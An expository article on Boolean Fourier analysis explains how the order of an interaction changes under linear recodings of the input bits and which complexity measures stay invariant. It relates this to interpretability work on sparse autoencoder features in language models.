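# How the order of an interaction depends on the choice of input variables

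## What is the order of an interaction, and in which variables is it counted?

The order of an interaction is the number of variables one must consider together to account for an effect. If a drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount whatever else the patient takes, its effect has order one. If the amount depends on whether the patient also takes a second drug, the two drugs have an interaction of order two.

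Counting this way requires a list of variables. Take a string of twenty bits, each 0 or 1, and ask whether the number of 1s is odd. The answer is the parity of the bits, also called their XOR and written with the sign ⊕. If the last bit is a coin toss, someone who knows the other nineteen can only guess the parity, so it is an interaction of order twenty in the bits. Now suppose we describe the same strings by a list of features, one of which is "the number of 1s is odd". The answer then depends on a single variable and has order one, and both counts are correct because they use different variables.

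The puzzle has practical relevance to neural network research. Researchers split a network's internal state into a million or more learned features, and some hope that these features combine in simple ways, through low-order interactions.

### The Fourier expansion

A function of n bits assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings. For expansions, it helps to replace each 0/1 bit xᵢ with Xᵢ = (−1)^xᵢ, which is −1 for "true" and +1 for "false". *Basics of Boolean Fourier Analysis* (Bun, 2022) uses the same convention. In this notation, parity becomes multiplication, because a product of ±1 values is −1 exactly when an odd number of its factors are −1. For example, x₁ ⊕ x₂ in 0/1 notation is the same function as X₁X₂ in ±1 notation.

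Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, with one weight w(S) for each subset S of the variables (the empty subset gives the constant term):

f(X) = Σ_S w(S) · ∏_{i∈S} Xᵢ

O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls this sum the Fourier expansion. The expansion exists because, for any string a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢXᵢ)/2 equals 1 on a and 0 on every other string. Multiplying each product by its f(a) and adding the results over all a therefore gives a sum that agrees with f everywhere. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct variables.

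There is also only one such expansion. Let the bits be independent fair coin tosses. Each Xᵢ then averages to zero, and so does any product of distinct Xᵢ. Multiply the parity over S by the parity over T: the variables that the two sets share cancel as squares, and what remains is the parity of the variables that lie in exactly one of the sets. Its average is 0 unless S = T, in which case it is 1. So if one multiplies f by the parity over S and takes the average, every term drops out except one:

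w(S) = E[ f(X) · ∏_{i∈S} Xᵢ ]

The right-hand side depends on f alone, which leaves no room for a second set of weights.

The order of f, or its Fourier degree, is the size of the largest set S for which w(S) is not zero. *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (de Wolf, 2008) defines degree in the same way. A function of order one is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus a separate contribution from each variable.

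Two-bit AND, with value 1 if both bits are true and 0 otherwise, shows the formula at work. Only the string (−1, −1) contributes to the average, and it turns up a quarter of the time, so each weight is 1/4 times the parity of that string over S. This gives

AND(X₁, X₂) = (1 − X₁ − X₂ + X₁X₂)/4

which has order two. Three-bit parity is simply X₁X₂X₃, a single term of order three, and the parity of twenty bits is a single term of order twenty. The two kinds of function differ in what their lower terms offer. A person who learns that X₁ is false already knows the value of the AND, whereas the parity has no lower terms at all, and no two of its three bits give any hint of the answer.

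The order of a function can be lower than the number of variables it depends on. The sum X₁ + X₂ + … + X₂₀ depends on twenty variables but has order one. The rule "if X₁ is true, return X₂, otherwise return X₃" can be written as [(1 − X₁)X₂ + (1 + X₁)X₃]/2, which depends on three variables but has order two.

### Exact order and the share of variance

One nonzero weight is enough to fix the order, however small the weight is. The function X₁ + 0.1·X₁X₂⋯X₂₀ has order twenty, yet X₁ alone predicts it very well. O'Donnell shows that for independent fair bits, the variance of f is the sum of its squared weights over all nonempty sets, so we can calculate the share of the variance that comes from sets of more than r variables. In the example, sets of more than one variable contribute 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the variance.

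| Function | Exact order | Share of variance above order one |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ + 0.1·X₁X₂⋯X₂₀ | 20 | about 1% |
| Majority of three bits, (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ − X₁X₂X₃)/2 | 3 | 25% |
| AND of two bits | 2 | 33% |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | 100% |
| AND of twenty bits | 20 | more than 99.99% |

The share in the last row is enormous because the AND of twenty bits has 2²⁰ weights of equal size, and only twenty of them belong to single variables. But the share is a fraction of the function's variance, which may itself be tiny. This AND is 0 on all but one of about a million strings, so someone who always answers "0" will almost never be wrong.

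Empirical work on neural networks nearly always concerns the share of variance that belongs to interactions above a given order, not the exact order. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions among the inputs of a language model, call a function "low degree" if its large weights fall on small sets, even if many small weights fall on large ones. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, define for each r the fraction of the variance in a model's response that the best approximation of order r misses. At r = 1 this is the first-order residual, and a value of 0.05 means that an additive approximation explains 95% of the variance. They prove that when each variable is switched on or off independently of the others, the fraction is exactly the share that belongs to interactions above order r. It is zero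 only if the exact order is r or less. Making some strings more common than others changes the share, but it doesn't change the exact order as long as every string can still occur.

### Changes that leave the order alone

Some changes of variables leave the order of an interaction unchanged. Renaming the variables permutes the sets S without changing their sizes. Negating a variable, so that Xᵢ becomes −Xᵢ, flips the sign of every weight whose set contains i, but nonzero weights stay nonzero. For example, OR is false exactly when both negated bits are true, so it equals 1 − AND(−X₁, −X₂) = (3 − X₁ − X₂ − X₁X₂)/4, which is again of order two. A single bit has no other one-to-one recodings, because its two values can only stay the same or swap.

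Switching back to the values 0 and 1 also leaves the order unchanged. With xᵢ = (1 − Xᵢ)/2, a product of k of the xᵢ expands into one parity of k variables plus parities of fewer variables, so the largest set of variables in any term keeps its size. But the number of terms can change greatly. The AND of twenty bits is the single product x₁x₂⋯x₂₀ in 0/1 notation and a sum of about a million parities in ±1 notation. This matters when comparing papers, because some count ANDs of variables and others count parities, and a function with few terms of one kind may have very many of the other.

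New input variables can change the order of an interaction only if at least one of them combines several old ones, as when parities of bits replace all the original bits.

### Dictionary features

For a neural network, the choice of variables is not obvious. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The individual entries, or neurons, are one possible choice of variables, but they are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,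 2022) demonstrates in small artificial networks that this is possible if few features are active at once.

A dictionary feature is one such direction, found by a learning method. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder, a small model that researchers train on the activations of the large one. It works in two steps. An encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a learned matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the negative results to zero, which yields a long list of feature activations aᵢ ≥ 0. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as

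h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed offset. Training reduces the rebuilding error and at the same time penalises large feature activations, and the penalty drives most of the aᵢ to zero on any given input. Some newer versions do without the penalty: *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) relies on autoencoders that zero out every activation below a learned threshold, or that keep only the k largest. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers inspect the texts on which a feature is most active and name it afterwards.

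Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (a word or part of a word), and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A million features is still a normal size for a dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covers dictionaries of 32,000 to 1 million features for a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

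Feature activations are continuous, but they can be turned into bits. Ma and colleagues pick the sixteen most active features on a prompt, keep or remove each one's contribution aᵢdᵢ, and record how the model's output responds. The response is then a function of sixteen bits, each indicating whether a feature was kept, so it has a Fourier expansion and an order.

### Why the order matters for a million features

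A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. A computer that examined a billion combinations per second would need under nine minutes for the pairs, a little over five years for the triples, and more than a million years for the sets of four. Sparsity reduces the number of combinations to examine on any single input, since 300 active features form only 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. It helps less with a guarantee about all inputs, which must cover any combination that might become active together.

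Some researchers have had guarantees of that kind in mind. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, asks how anyone could support a claim such as "a model will never lie", and suggests that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over". Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues proposed much the same aim a year earlier. An Alignment Forum essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes the resulting strategy as checking whether each feature is safe, and doubts the strong assumptions behind it. Checking a million features is feasible, but it can show that the model is safe only if the effect of a combination follows from the effects of its members. Two features that are harmless separately may cause harm through an AND, which a check of single features would miss.

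So the plan works only if most interactions, especially those of high order, are absent or negligible. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) introduces a training penalty on interactions between the features of a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers from one set of features. Part of the stated motive is that one could then monitor single features and skip the exponentially many interactions.

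Work on other kinds of variables states the general hope most clearly. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two observations, that few of the possible interactions influence a model's output much and that those few tend to involve a small number of variables. If both are right, finding the influential interactions can take much less computation. According to Kang and colleagues, listing every interaction up to order d among n variables takes on the order of nᵈ steps, whereas their search grows roughly in proportion to n for a fixed number of influential interactions of bounded order. In their experiments, most of the influential interactions involved fewer than five inputs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) likewise reports that in various trained networks only a few of the 2ⁿ possible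 interactions had a strength above 5% of the strongest. The theory gives limited independent support for low order because it partly assumes it. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists the absence of extremely high-order interactions among the conditions from which sparsity follows.

The variables that Butler and colleagues study are pieces of the input, training examples and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), not dictionary features. A low order in those variables does not imply a low order in dictionary features, or the reverse. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" each look negative but together express praise. This interaction has order two when the variables are words, but it would have order one in a dictionary with a feature for "never fails".

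## How does the order change when bits are replaced by parities of bits?

The simplest change of variables that can change a function's order replaces one bit with a parity, for example x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. In a linear recoding, every new bit is a parity of old bits, and the new string must determine the old one. The parities x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂ ⊕ x₃ and x₁ ⊕ x₃ fail this condition because they stay the same when all three bits flip, so 000 and 111 would get the same new string.

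We can write a linear recoding of the bit string x as y = Mx, where M is a square matrix of 0s and 1s and all sums are modulo 2. Each new bit yᵢ is the parity of the old bits that have a 1 in row i of M. The new string determines the old one exactly when M has an inverse modulo 2.

### The transformation rule

Give each parity a label s, a string of n bits with a 1 for every variable that the parity contains. With three bits, X₁X₃ has the label 101. In 0/1 notation the parity is s·x = s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ modulo 2, and in ±1 notation it is (−1)^(s·x). Substituting x = M⁻¹y gives

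s·x = sᵀM⁻¹y = ((M⁻¹)ᵀs)·y

so the parity of the old bits with label s is the same function as the parity of the new bits with label t(s) = (M⁻¹)ᵀs. A single parity always becomes a single parity, never a sum of several. Now apply this to every term of the Fourier expansion:

f = Σ_s w(s) · (−1)^(s·x) = Σ_s w(s) · (−1)^(t(s)·y)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of parities of the new bits. A function has only one such sum, so this is its Fourier expansion in the new bits. Each weight keeps its value but gets a new label. The order is the largest number of 1s in any label with a nonzero weight, so relabeling can raise or lower it.

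Tsang, Xie and Zhang (2015), in *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials*, state the rule in the opposite direction, as a formula for the old label in terms of the new one. Chakraborty, Mande and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Chang's-lemma-type bounds for Boolean functions*, start from a linear change of the labels and note that it amounts to applying the inverse transpose to the inputs. Small examples don't require the matrix, because one can write each old variable as a product of new ones, substitute, and cancel the squares.

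If the old bits are independent fair coin tosses, so are the new ones, because all 2ⁿ strings remain equally likely. The share of variance above order one therefore has the same meaning in both sets of variables.

### Three bits in full

Suppose Y₁ = X₁X₂X₃, Y₂ = X₂ and Y₃ = X₃. Multiplying the three gives X₁X₂²X₃² = X₁, so the inverse is X₁ = Y₁Y₂Y₃, X₂ = Y₂ and X₃ = Y₃. The matrix M has rows 111, 010 and 001 and is its own inverse. Its transpose has rows 100, 110 and 101. Applying the transpose to the label 111 gives 1 in the first place, 1 + 1 = 0 in the second and 1 + 1 = 0 in the third. The new label is 100, the label of Y₁. The other six nonzero labels transform in the same way.

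| Parity of the old bits | Same function in the new bits | Old order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Y₁Y₂Y₃ | 1 | 3 |
| X₂ | Y₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | Y₃ | 1 | 1 |
| X₁X₂ | Y₁Y₃ | 2 | 2 |
| X₁X₃ | Y₁Y₂ | 2 | 2 |
| X₂X₃ | Y₂Y₃ | 2 | 2 |
| X₁X₂X₃ | Y₁ | 3 | 1 |

The three-bit parity falls from order three to order one, and the plain variable X₁ rises from one to three. The relation between the two sets of variables is symmetric, so someone who started with the Y variables would regard X₁ as the complicated three-way parity.

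The AND of X₁ and X₂ changes too:

(1 − X₁ − X₂ + X₁X₂)/4 = (1 − Y₁Y₂Y₃ − Y₂ + Y₁Y₃)/4

The order rises from two to three. The three nonconstant weights are equal in size, and the number of them above order one rises from one to two, so the share of variance above order one goes from 33% to 67%.

This recoding is one of 168 linear recodings of three bits, including those that only reorder the bits. The first new bit can be any of the seven nonempty parities, the second any of the other six, and the third any of the four that are neither of the first two nor their product, which gives 7 × 6 × 4 = 168. The same argument gives 20,160 for four bits, and *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* (Beretta, Battistin and colleagues, 2017) reports both numbers. The three parities in the AND form a closed triple, in which the product of any two is the third, and a linear recoding always maps them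 to a closed triple. Three bits have seven closed triples, and exactly 24 of the 168 recodings lead to each.

- Three triples consist of two single variables and their product. The AND then has order two, with 33% of its variance above order one.
- Three triples consist of a single variable, the product of the other two, and the product of all three. The AND has order three and the share is 67%.
- One triple consists of the three pairs. The AND has order two, but the share is 100%.

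So 72 of the 168 recodings leave the AND as it was, and none of them makes it simpler.

The majority of three bits can become simpler, at least in its exact order. Choose Y₁ = X₁, Y₂ = X₂ and Y₃ = X₁X₃. Then X₃ = Y₁Y₃ and X₁X₂X₃ = Y₂Y₃, so

(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ − X₁X₂X₃)/2 = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₁Y₃ − Y₂Y₃)/2

which has order two. The new formula is a rule for counting votes. Y₃ records whether the first and third voters disagree. If they agree, the first voter's choice wins, and if they disagree, the second voter decides. But two of the four equal weights now lie above order one, compared with one before, and the share of variance above order one has doubled from 25% to 50%. A change of variables can lower the exact order of a function and at the same time make an additive approximation worse.

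### How many parities can have order one

In the three-bit table, three parities have order one, three have order two and one has order three, both before and after the recoding. Linear recodings of any number of bits keep the number of parities at each order the same. The matrix (M⁻¹)ᵀ has an inverse, so it sends different labels to different labels and the all-zero label to itself. A linear recoding of n bits therefore rearranges the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty parities. In any basis, meaning any set of variables that a linear recoding can produce, exactly n of them have order one, n(n − 1)/2 have order two, and so on.

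With twenty bits there are 1,048,575 nonempty parities, of which 20 have order one, 190 have order two and 184,756 have order ten. A recoding decides which parities occupy the twenty places at order one, but it cannot create a twenty-first. Replacing x₁ by the parity of all twenty bits brings that parity down from order twenty to order one, and it sends X₁ from order one to order twenty. Averaged over all nonempty parities, the order stays just above ten whatever we do, so no linear recoding simplifies functions in general. It can only suit some functions at the expense of others. (The count applies to linear recodings alone. Three bits have 40,320 one-to-one recodings in all, and most of them turn some parity into a sum of several.)

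Beretta and colleagues similarly conclude, from statistical physics, that low-order interactions "do not have a privileged status". In their terms, a variable with the values ±1 is a spin and a linear recoding is a "gauge transformation". They study probability models in which the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum of chosen parities. If two researchers analyse the same data, one in the original spins and the other in recoded ones, they must agree about which models fit better once the models are translated. But a model with only pairwise terms for the first researcher may have terms of any order for the second. In the paper's example with four spins, one model contains all seven nonempty parities of the first three. Recoding can turn it into any of fourteen other models, including one with all six pairs and the product of all four spins.

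They also propose using this to test whether a dataset is genuinely pairwise, by fitting a pairwise model and its recoded versions to the data and comparing the fits. All versions have the same number of parameters and the same flexibility, so the quality of the fit can decide between them. If the pairwise version fits clearly better, the original spins are a special choice of variables for those data.

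A random recoding usually turns each old variable into a parity of about half the new ones. The label of an old variable xᵢ becomes row i of M⁻¹. If every invertible M is equally likely, so is every invertible M⁻¹, and each of its rows is equally likely to be any nonzero string. Such a string contains about n/2 ones on average. With twenty bits, an old variable becomes a parity of between six and fourteen new variables in about 96% of cases, and the chance that it remains a single variable is about one in 52,000. The additive function X₁ + X₂ + … + X₂₀ usually has an order between 13 and 15 after the recoding. Finding that a function has low order in a given set of variables is therefore informative about those variables, since the same function would have high order in nearly all other sets.

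### When a recoding can make a function additive

Since a recoding moves labels and leaves weights alone, whether it can bring a function down to order one depends only on which labels have nonzero weights. The condition is exact:

**A function becomes additive under some linear recoding exactly when the nonempty parities in its Fourier expansion are linearly independent modulo 2.**

These parities are linearly independent modulo 2 if no collection of one or more of them multiplies to the constant 1. A product of parities is 1 on every string only if each variable occurs in it an even number of times. For example, X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂ are dependent, because their product is X₁²X₂² = 1. Beretta and colleagues call a collection whose product is 1 a loop.

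To prove the condition necessary, suppose f is additive in the new bits. Its nonempty parities in those bits are then distinct single variables, so their labels each have a single 1, in different places, and are linearly independent. Multiplying these labels by Mᵀ gives the old labels, which are also independent because Mᵀ is invertible.

To prove it sufficient, suppose the labels s₁, …, s_k of f are independent. If k is less than n, add any label that is not a sum of those already on the list, and repeat until there are n. Let M be the matrix with these n labels as its rows. Independent rows make M invertible, so y = Mx is a linear recoding, and by construction Yᵢ is the parity with label sᵢ. In the new bits,

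f = w(∅) + w(s₁)Y₁ + … + w(s_k)Y_k

which has order one.

*Linear isomorphism testing of Boolean functions with small approximate spectral norm* (Ghosh, Kayal and colleagues, 2023) uses the second half of the proof as a procedure for saving communication. Two parties each hold a function and want to know whether some linear recoding of the input bits brings the two functions close together. One party, the sender, approximates its function by the sign of a sum of relatively few parities. Describing a single parity of n bits may take about n bits, so the sender picks an independent set of the parities, relabels them as single variables, and describes the remaining parities as products of these. The length of the message then depends on the number of parities rather than on n.

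Ghosh and colleagues also need to find dependences among parities without knowing which bits each parity contains. They have only the parities' values on random strings, so they multiply the values in a collection. The product is 1 on every string if the collection forms a loop. Otherwise it is a nonempty parity, which equals 1 on only half of all strings. After thirty random strings, the chance of mistaking a particular collection for a loop is below one in a billion.

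At most n parities of n bits can be independent, so a function whose expansion has more than n nonempty parities is not additive in any basis. With four bits, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets of nonempty parities. Based on Beretta and colleagues' counts, 1,381 of these sets (about 4%) are independent.

By contrast, a linear recoding can often make a function with few terms additive. The sum of ten nonempty parities of twenty bits, chosen at random, usually has order twelve or higher in the original bits. But the ten parities are linearly independent in 99.9% of cases, and then some linear recoding makes their sum additive. With twenty random parities, the chance of independence is still about 29%. A high order in the original bits is therefore weak evidence that a function with few terms is hard to simplify.

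At the other extreme, the AND of twenty bits has order twenty in every basis. None of its weights is zero, and a change of basis only shuffles their labels, so the product of all twenty variables always has a nonzero weight.

### Chains, rings and domain walls

Consider the function X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ + X₃X₄, in which each variable interacts with its neighbours in a chain. It has order two. Its three parities are independent: X₁ occurs only in the first and X₄ only in the last, so a loop could contain neither, and the middle term alone is not constant. By the criterion, some linear recoding makes the function additive. Take

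Y₁ = X₁X₂, Y₂ = X₂X₃, Y₃ = X₃X₄, Y₄ = X₄

where Y₄ is there to keep the recoding one-to-one. The function becomes Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃. In exchange, the original variables become more complicated, with X₃ = Y₃Y₄, X₂ = Y₂Y₃Y₄ and X₁ = Y₁Y₂Y₃Y₄.

Physicists have long used these variables. In the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, each atom in a row has a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. The energy of a chain of four is −J(X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ + X₃X₄), where J is the strength of the coupling. A domain wall is a place where two neighbours point in opposite directions, so Yᵢ = −1 means there is a wall between atoms i and i + 1. Each wall adds 2J to the energy, wherever the others are. At a given temperature, neighbouring spins are correlated, but the walls occur independently, like tosses of a biased coin. In *Domain statistics in a finite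 Ising chain*, Denisov and Hänggi derive the probability distributions of the number of walls in a finite chain with free ends and of the lengths of the stretches between them.

A magnetic field that acts on one atom adds a term such as X₁ to the energy. The four parities in the energy are still independent, and choosing Y₄ = X₁ instead of Y₄ = X₄ makes the energy additive again. With a field on two atoms, the energy contains five parities of four bits. These must be dependent, so no linear recoding makes the energy additive.

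Closing the chain into a ring has the same effect. The extra term X₄X₁ joins the last atom to the first, and in the wall variables it is

X₄X₁ = (X₁X₂)(X₂X₃)(X₃X₄) = Y₁Y₂Y₃

because X₂ and X₃ each occur twice and cancel. The whole function becomes Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₁Y₂Y₃, which has order three, whereas in the spins it had order two. The variables that simplified the chain make the ring more complicated. No other linear recoding makes the ring additive, since the product of its four parities is 1, and order two is the best that any basis can offer.

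A walk once around the ring ends at the spin where it began, so it must cross an even number of walls. *A curious mapping between supersymmetric quantum chains* (2017) relies on the same fact when it sorts the states of a ring by their number of domain walls. The ring's energy would again be a plain sum if we described it by all four wall variables, including X₄X₁, but only eight of the sixteen wall patterns can occur, and each fits two opposite arrangements of the spins.

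## Which measures of complexity stay the same under a change of variables?

The parity of twenty bits can have any order from one to twenty, depending on the linear basis, but the AND of twenty bits has order twenty in every linear basis. The AND's order is therefore a property of the function itself, not of the variables used to write it. Fewer such properties stay the same when we allow more recodings. With twenty bits, about 2⁸¹ recodings only permute and negate the variables, about 2⁴¹⁸ combine a linear recoding with negations, and the total number of one-to-one recodings is more than 2 to the power of 19 million.

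Apart from permutations and negations of the variables, no recoding preserves the order of every function. If a recoding preserves all orders, each new bit must have order one in the old bits, because it has order one in the new bits. A true/false function of order one is always a single variable or its negation, as *A Survey of Cameron-Liebler Sets and Low Degree Boolean Functions* (2024) notes. If two variables had nonzero weights, flipping either one would change the output by the full gap between "true" and "false". From a suitable starting string, flipping both would then change it by twice the gap, which is impossible. So the new bits are the old ones in some order, possibly negated.

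### Measures that linear recodings preserve

From here on, we also write the output of a true/false function as ±1, with −1 for "true". The majority of three bits is a good test case because a linear recoding can lower its order from three to two.

Linear recodings only relabel the weights, and negating a variable changes at most their signs. Both therefore preserve the list of the weights' sizes, and with it the Fourier sparsity (the number of nonzero weights) and the spectral norm (the sum of the sizes). Majority has four nonzero weights of size ½, so its sparsity is 4 and its spectral norm is 2 in every linear basis. The squared weights of a true/false function always sum to 1, so its spectral norm lies between 1 and the square root of its sparsity. The spectral norm equals 1 only for a single parity or its negation.

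The Fourier dimension is the smallest number of parities whose values together determine the function. It is 1 for the parity of twenty bits and 3 for the majority of three bits. Sanyal (2018), in *Sub-linear Upper Bounds on Fourier dimension of Boolean Functions*, instead defines it as the largest number of linearly independent labels with nonzero weights, and proves that the two definitions agree. Multiplying parities from a largest independent set gives all the others in the expansion, so the values of the parities in that set determine the function. Conversely, if k independent parities determine f, some linear recoding turns them into the variables Y₁ to Y_k, and f depends only on those variables. Every label in its expansion then has its 1s in the first k places, so at most k of these labels can be independent.

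Lovett (2016), in *The Fourier structure of low degree polynomials*, calls a function of this kind a linear junta. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables. Lovett also gives a way to find the dimension without computing any weights, by counting the patterns of flips that never change the output. A function of dimension k on n bits has exactly 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such patterns, including the one that flips nothing. For the parity of twenty bits, they are the 2¹⁹ patterns that flip an even number of bits, so k = 1.

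The algebraic degree of a function, meaning its degree as a polynomial modulo 2, stays the same under any invertible linear recoding of the bits. Parity, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x₂₀, has degree one, and majority, x₁x₂ ⊕ x₁x₃ ⊕ x₂x₃, has degree two. A linear recoding replaces each old bit with a sum of new bits modulo 2, so a product of k old bits multiplies out into products of at most k new ones. The degree therefore cannot rise, and it cannot fall because the reverse recoding would then raise it.

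The last measure is the depth of a parity decision tree. Such a tree computes the output by querying the parities of sets of bits, choosing each query based on the previous answers. Its depth is the number of queries it needs in the worst case. For the majority of three bits, two queries are enough. The first checks whether x₁ and x₃ differ, and the second reads x₂ if they do or x₁ if they don't. A tree that can query only single bits sometimes needs three queries. Since every parity of the old bits is also a parity of the new bits, a tree for one basis can be translated into a tree of the same depth for any other.

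These measures can come apart. With ±1 outputs, the AND of two bits is (1 + X₁ + X₂ − X₁X₂)/2. It has the same sparsity, weight sizes, algebraic degree and question count as majority, but its Fourier dimension is 2 instead of 3. The two functions are closely related, since

majority = (x₁ ⊕ x₃)(x₂ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ x₃

which is an AND of two parities, combined by XOR with one more bit.

The gap between dimension and depth can be much larger. In the address function, the first k bits give the position of one of 2ᵏ data bits, and the output is that data bit. With ten address bits, the function has 1,034 variables, but eleven questions are enough if one reads the address first and then the right data bit. Sanyal observes that the Fourier dimension is the number of questions one needs when choosing them all in advance, which is 1,034 for this function. The function's sparsity is 4¹⁰, about a million.

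The dimension cannot be much larger than the square root of the sparsity, which here is 1,024. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the dimension is at most a constant times √(s·δ)·log s, where s is the sparsity and δ is the share of strings on which the function is true. The AND of twenty bits has s = 2²⁰ and δ = 2⁻²⁰, so √(s·δ) is 1 and log s is 20. The function's dimension is also 20.

### The lowest order in any linear basis

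Let d be the lowest order that a true/false function has in any linear basis. Twenty bits have about 2³⁹⁸ linear recodings, too many to search, but the measures that these recodings preserve still give a lower bound on d.

Algebraic degree gives the simplest limit. For each string on which f is true, multiply together xᵢ for every 1 in the string and 1 − xᵢ for every 0, and add up the products. The result is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that equals 1 where f is true and 0 elsewhere, and the number of variables in its largest term is the order of f. For majority it is

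x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

Reducing the coefficients modulo 2 turns this into the polynomial whose degree is the algebraic degree. The reduction removes terms with even coefficients, such as the three-way term here, and adds none, so the algebraic degree is never greater than the order. This holds in every linear basis, and the algebraic degree is the same in all of them, so d is at least the algebraic degree.

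Sparsity gives another limit. Take a basis in which f has order d and substitute xᵢ = (1 − Xᵢ)/2 in the same polynomial. A term with k variables contributes multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so every Fourier weight is a multiple of 1/2ᵈ. Switching the output to ±1 replaces f by 1 − 2f, which makes every weight a multiple of 2/2ᵈ. The square of a nonzero weight is then at least 1/4ᵈ⁻¹. As Tsang and colleagues also argue, the squares add up to 1, so there is room for at most 4ᵈ⁻¹ of them. Hence

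d ≥ 1 + ½ log₂ s

where s is the sparsity. The address function shows that one cannot improve this in general. With four address bits and sixteen data bits its sparsity is 256, so d is at least five, and five is its order in the original bits.

A low order also limits how many variables a true/false function can depend on. Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that such a function of order d depends on at most d·2ᵈ⁻¹ variables.

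1. A function of order k that is not zero everywhere is nonzero on at least 1/2ᵏ of all strings. Choose a term with k variables and fix all other variables in any way. The term survives, because no larger term exists that could cancel it, so at least one of the 2ᵏ settings of its variables gives a nonzero value.
2. Take half the difference between f with Xᵢ = +1 and f with Xᵢ = −1. This is a function of order at most d − 1, and it is nonzero exactly where flipping Xᵢ changes the output. If f depends on Xᵢ at all, flipping it therefore changes the output on at least 1/2ᵈ⁻¹ of the strings.
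3. That share is also the sum of the squared weights of all sets that contain i. Adding these sums over all variables counts each squared weight once for every variable in its set, which is at most d times. The total is at most d, so at most d·2ᵈ⁻¹ variables can matter.

Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, replaced the growing factor d with a constant and obtained a bound of 6.614·2ᵈ. Wellens (2020) extended their ideas in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, and *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (2026) gives 4.394·2ᵈ as Wellens's improved bound and the latest in the series. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks also constructed functions of order d with 3·2ᵈ⁻¹ − 2 variables, so Wellens's bound can be lowered by at most a factor of about three. For orders up to eight, the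 1994 formula still gives a smaller bound.

A true/false function that has order d in some linear basis depends on few parities of the original bits. For d = 3 the limit is twelve parities, whether there are twenty bits or a million. This limit holds only for true/false functions, because additive functions in general can depend on any number of variables. Conversely, a function of k parities has order at most k in a suitable basis, but for some functions, such as the AND of k bits, no linear basis gives a lower order.

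The inner product modulo 2 shows how far these measures can disagree. On twenty bits it is

x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ ⊕ … ⊕ x₁₉x₂₀

so its algebraic degree is two. In ±1 notation, the function is a product of ten factors of the form (1 + X₁ + X₂ − X₁X₂)/2, each with its own pair of variables. Multiplying them out gives 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ parities with weights of size 2⁻¹⁰. The sparsity bound shows that the order is at least eleven in every linear basis. In fact it is always twenty, because every parity has a nonzero weight, as with AND.

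No linear basis gives a good low-order approximation of the inner product either. All the weights have the same size, and only 21,700 of the 2²⁰ labels contain five or fewer 1s, so about 98% of the variance lies above order five in every linear basis.

| Function of twenty bits | Sparsity | Spectral norm | Fourier dimension | Algebraic degree | Parity tree depth | Lowest order in a linear basis |
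|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Address function (4 + 16 bits) | 256 | 16 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inner product | 2²⁰ | 1,024 | 20 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| AND | 2²⁰ | just under 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

AND is nearly as simple as a parity when measured by spectral norm, but it has the highest possible value in every other column. The inner product has a lower algebraic degree than the address function, although its lowest order is four times as high.

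Most functions resemble the last two rows. There are 2^1,048,576 true/false functions of twenty bits and at most 2^400 matrices that could recode the bits. A function of order ten or less in a given basis has algebraic degree at most ten. There are 616,666 products of ten or fewer variables, counting the empty product, so at most 2^616,666 functions have order ten or less in that basis. Even if every matrix gave a different set of functions, with no overlap, fewer than one function in 2^431,000 would have order ten or less in some linear basis.

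Algebraic degree is the same in every basis, so we can get a stronger result without counting the matrices. A function has algebraic degree below 19 only if its polynomial contains none of the 21 products of 19 or 20 variables. Each product appears in a random function's polynomial with probability ½, so about one function in 2.1 million has degree below 19. All other functions have order 19 or 20 in every linear basis.

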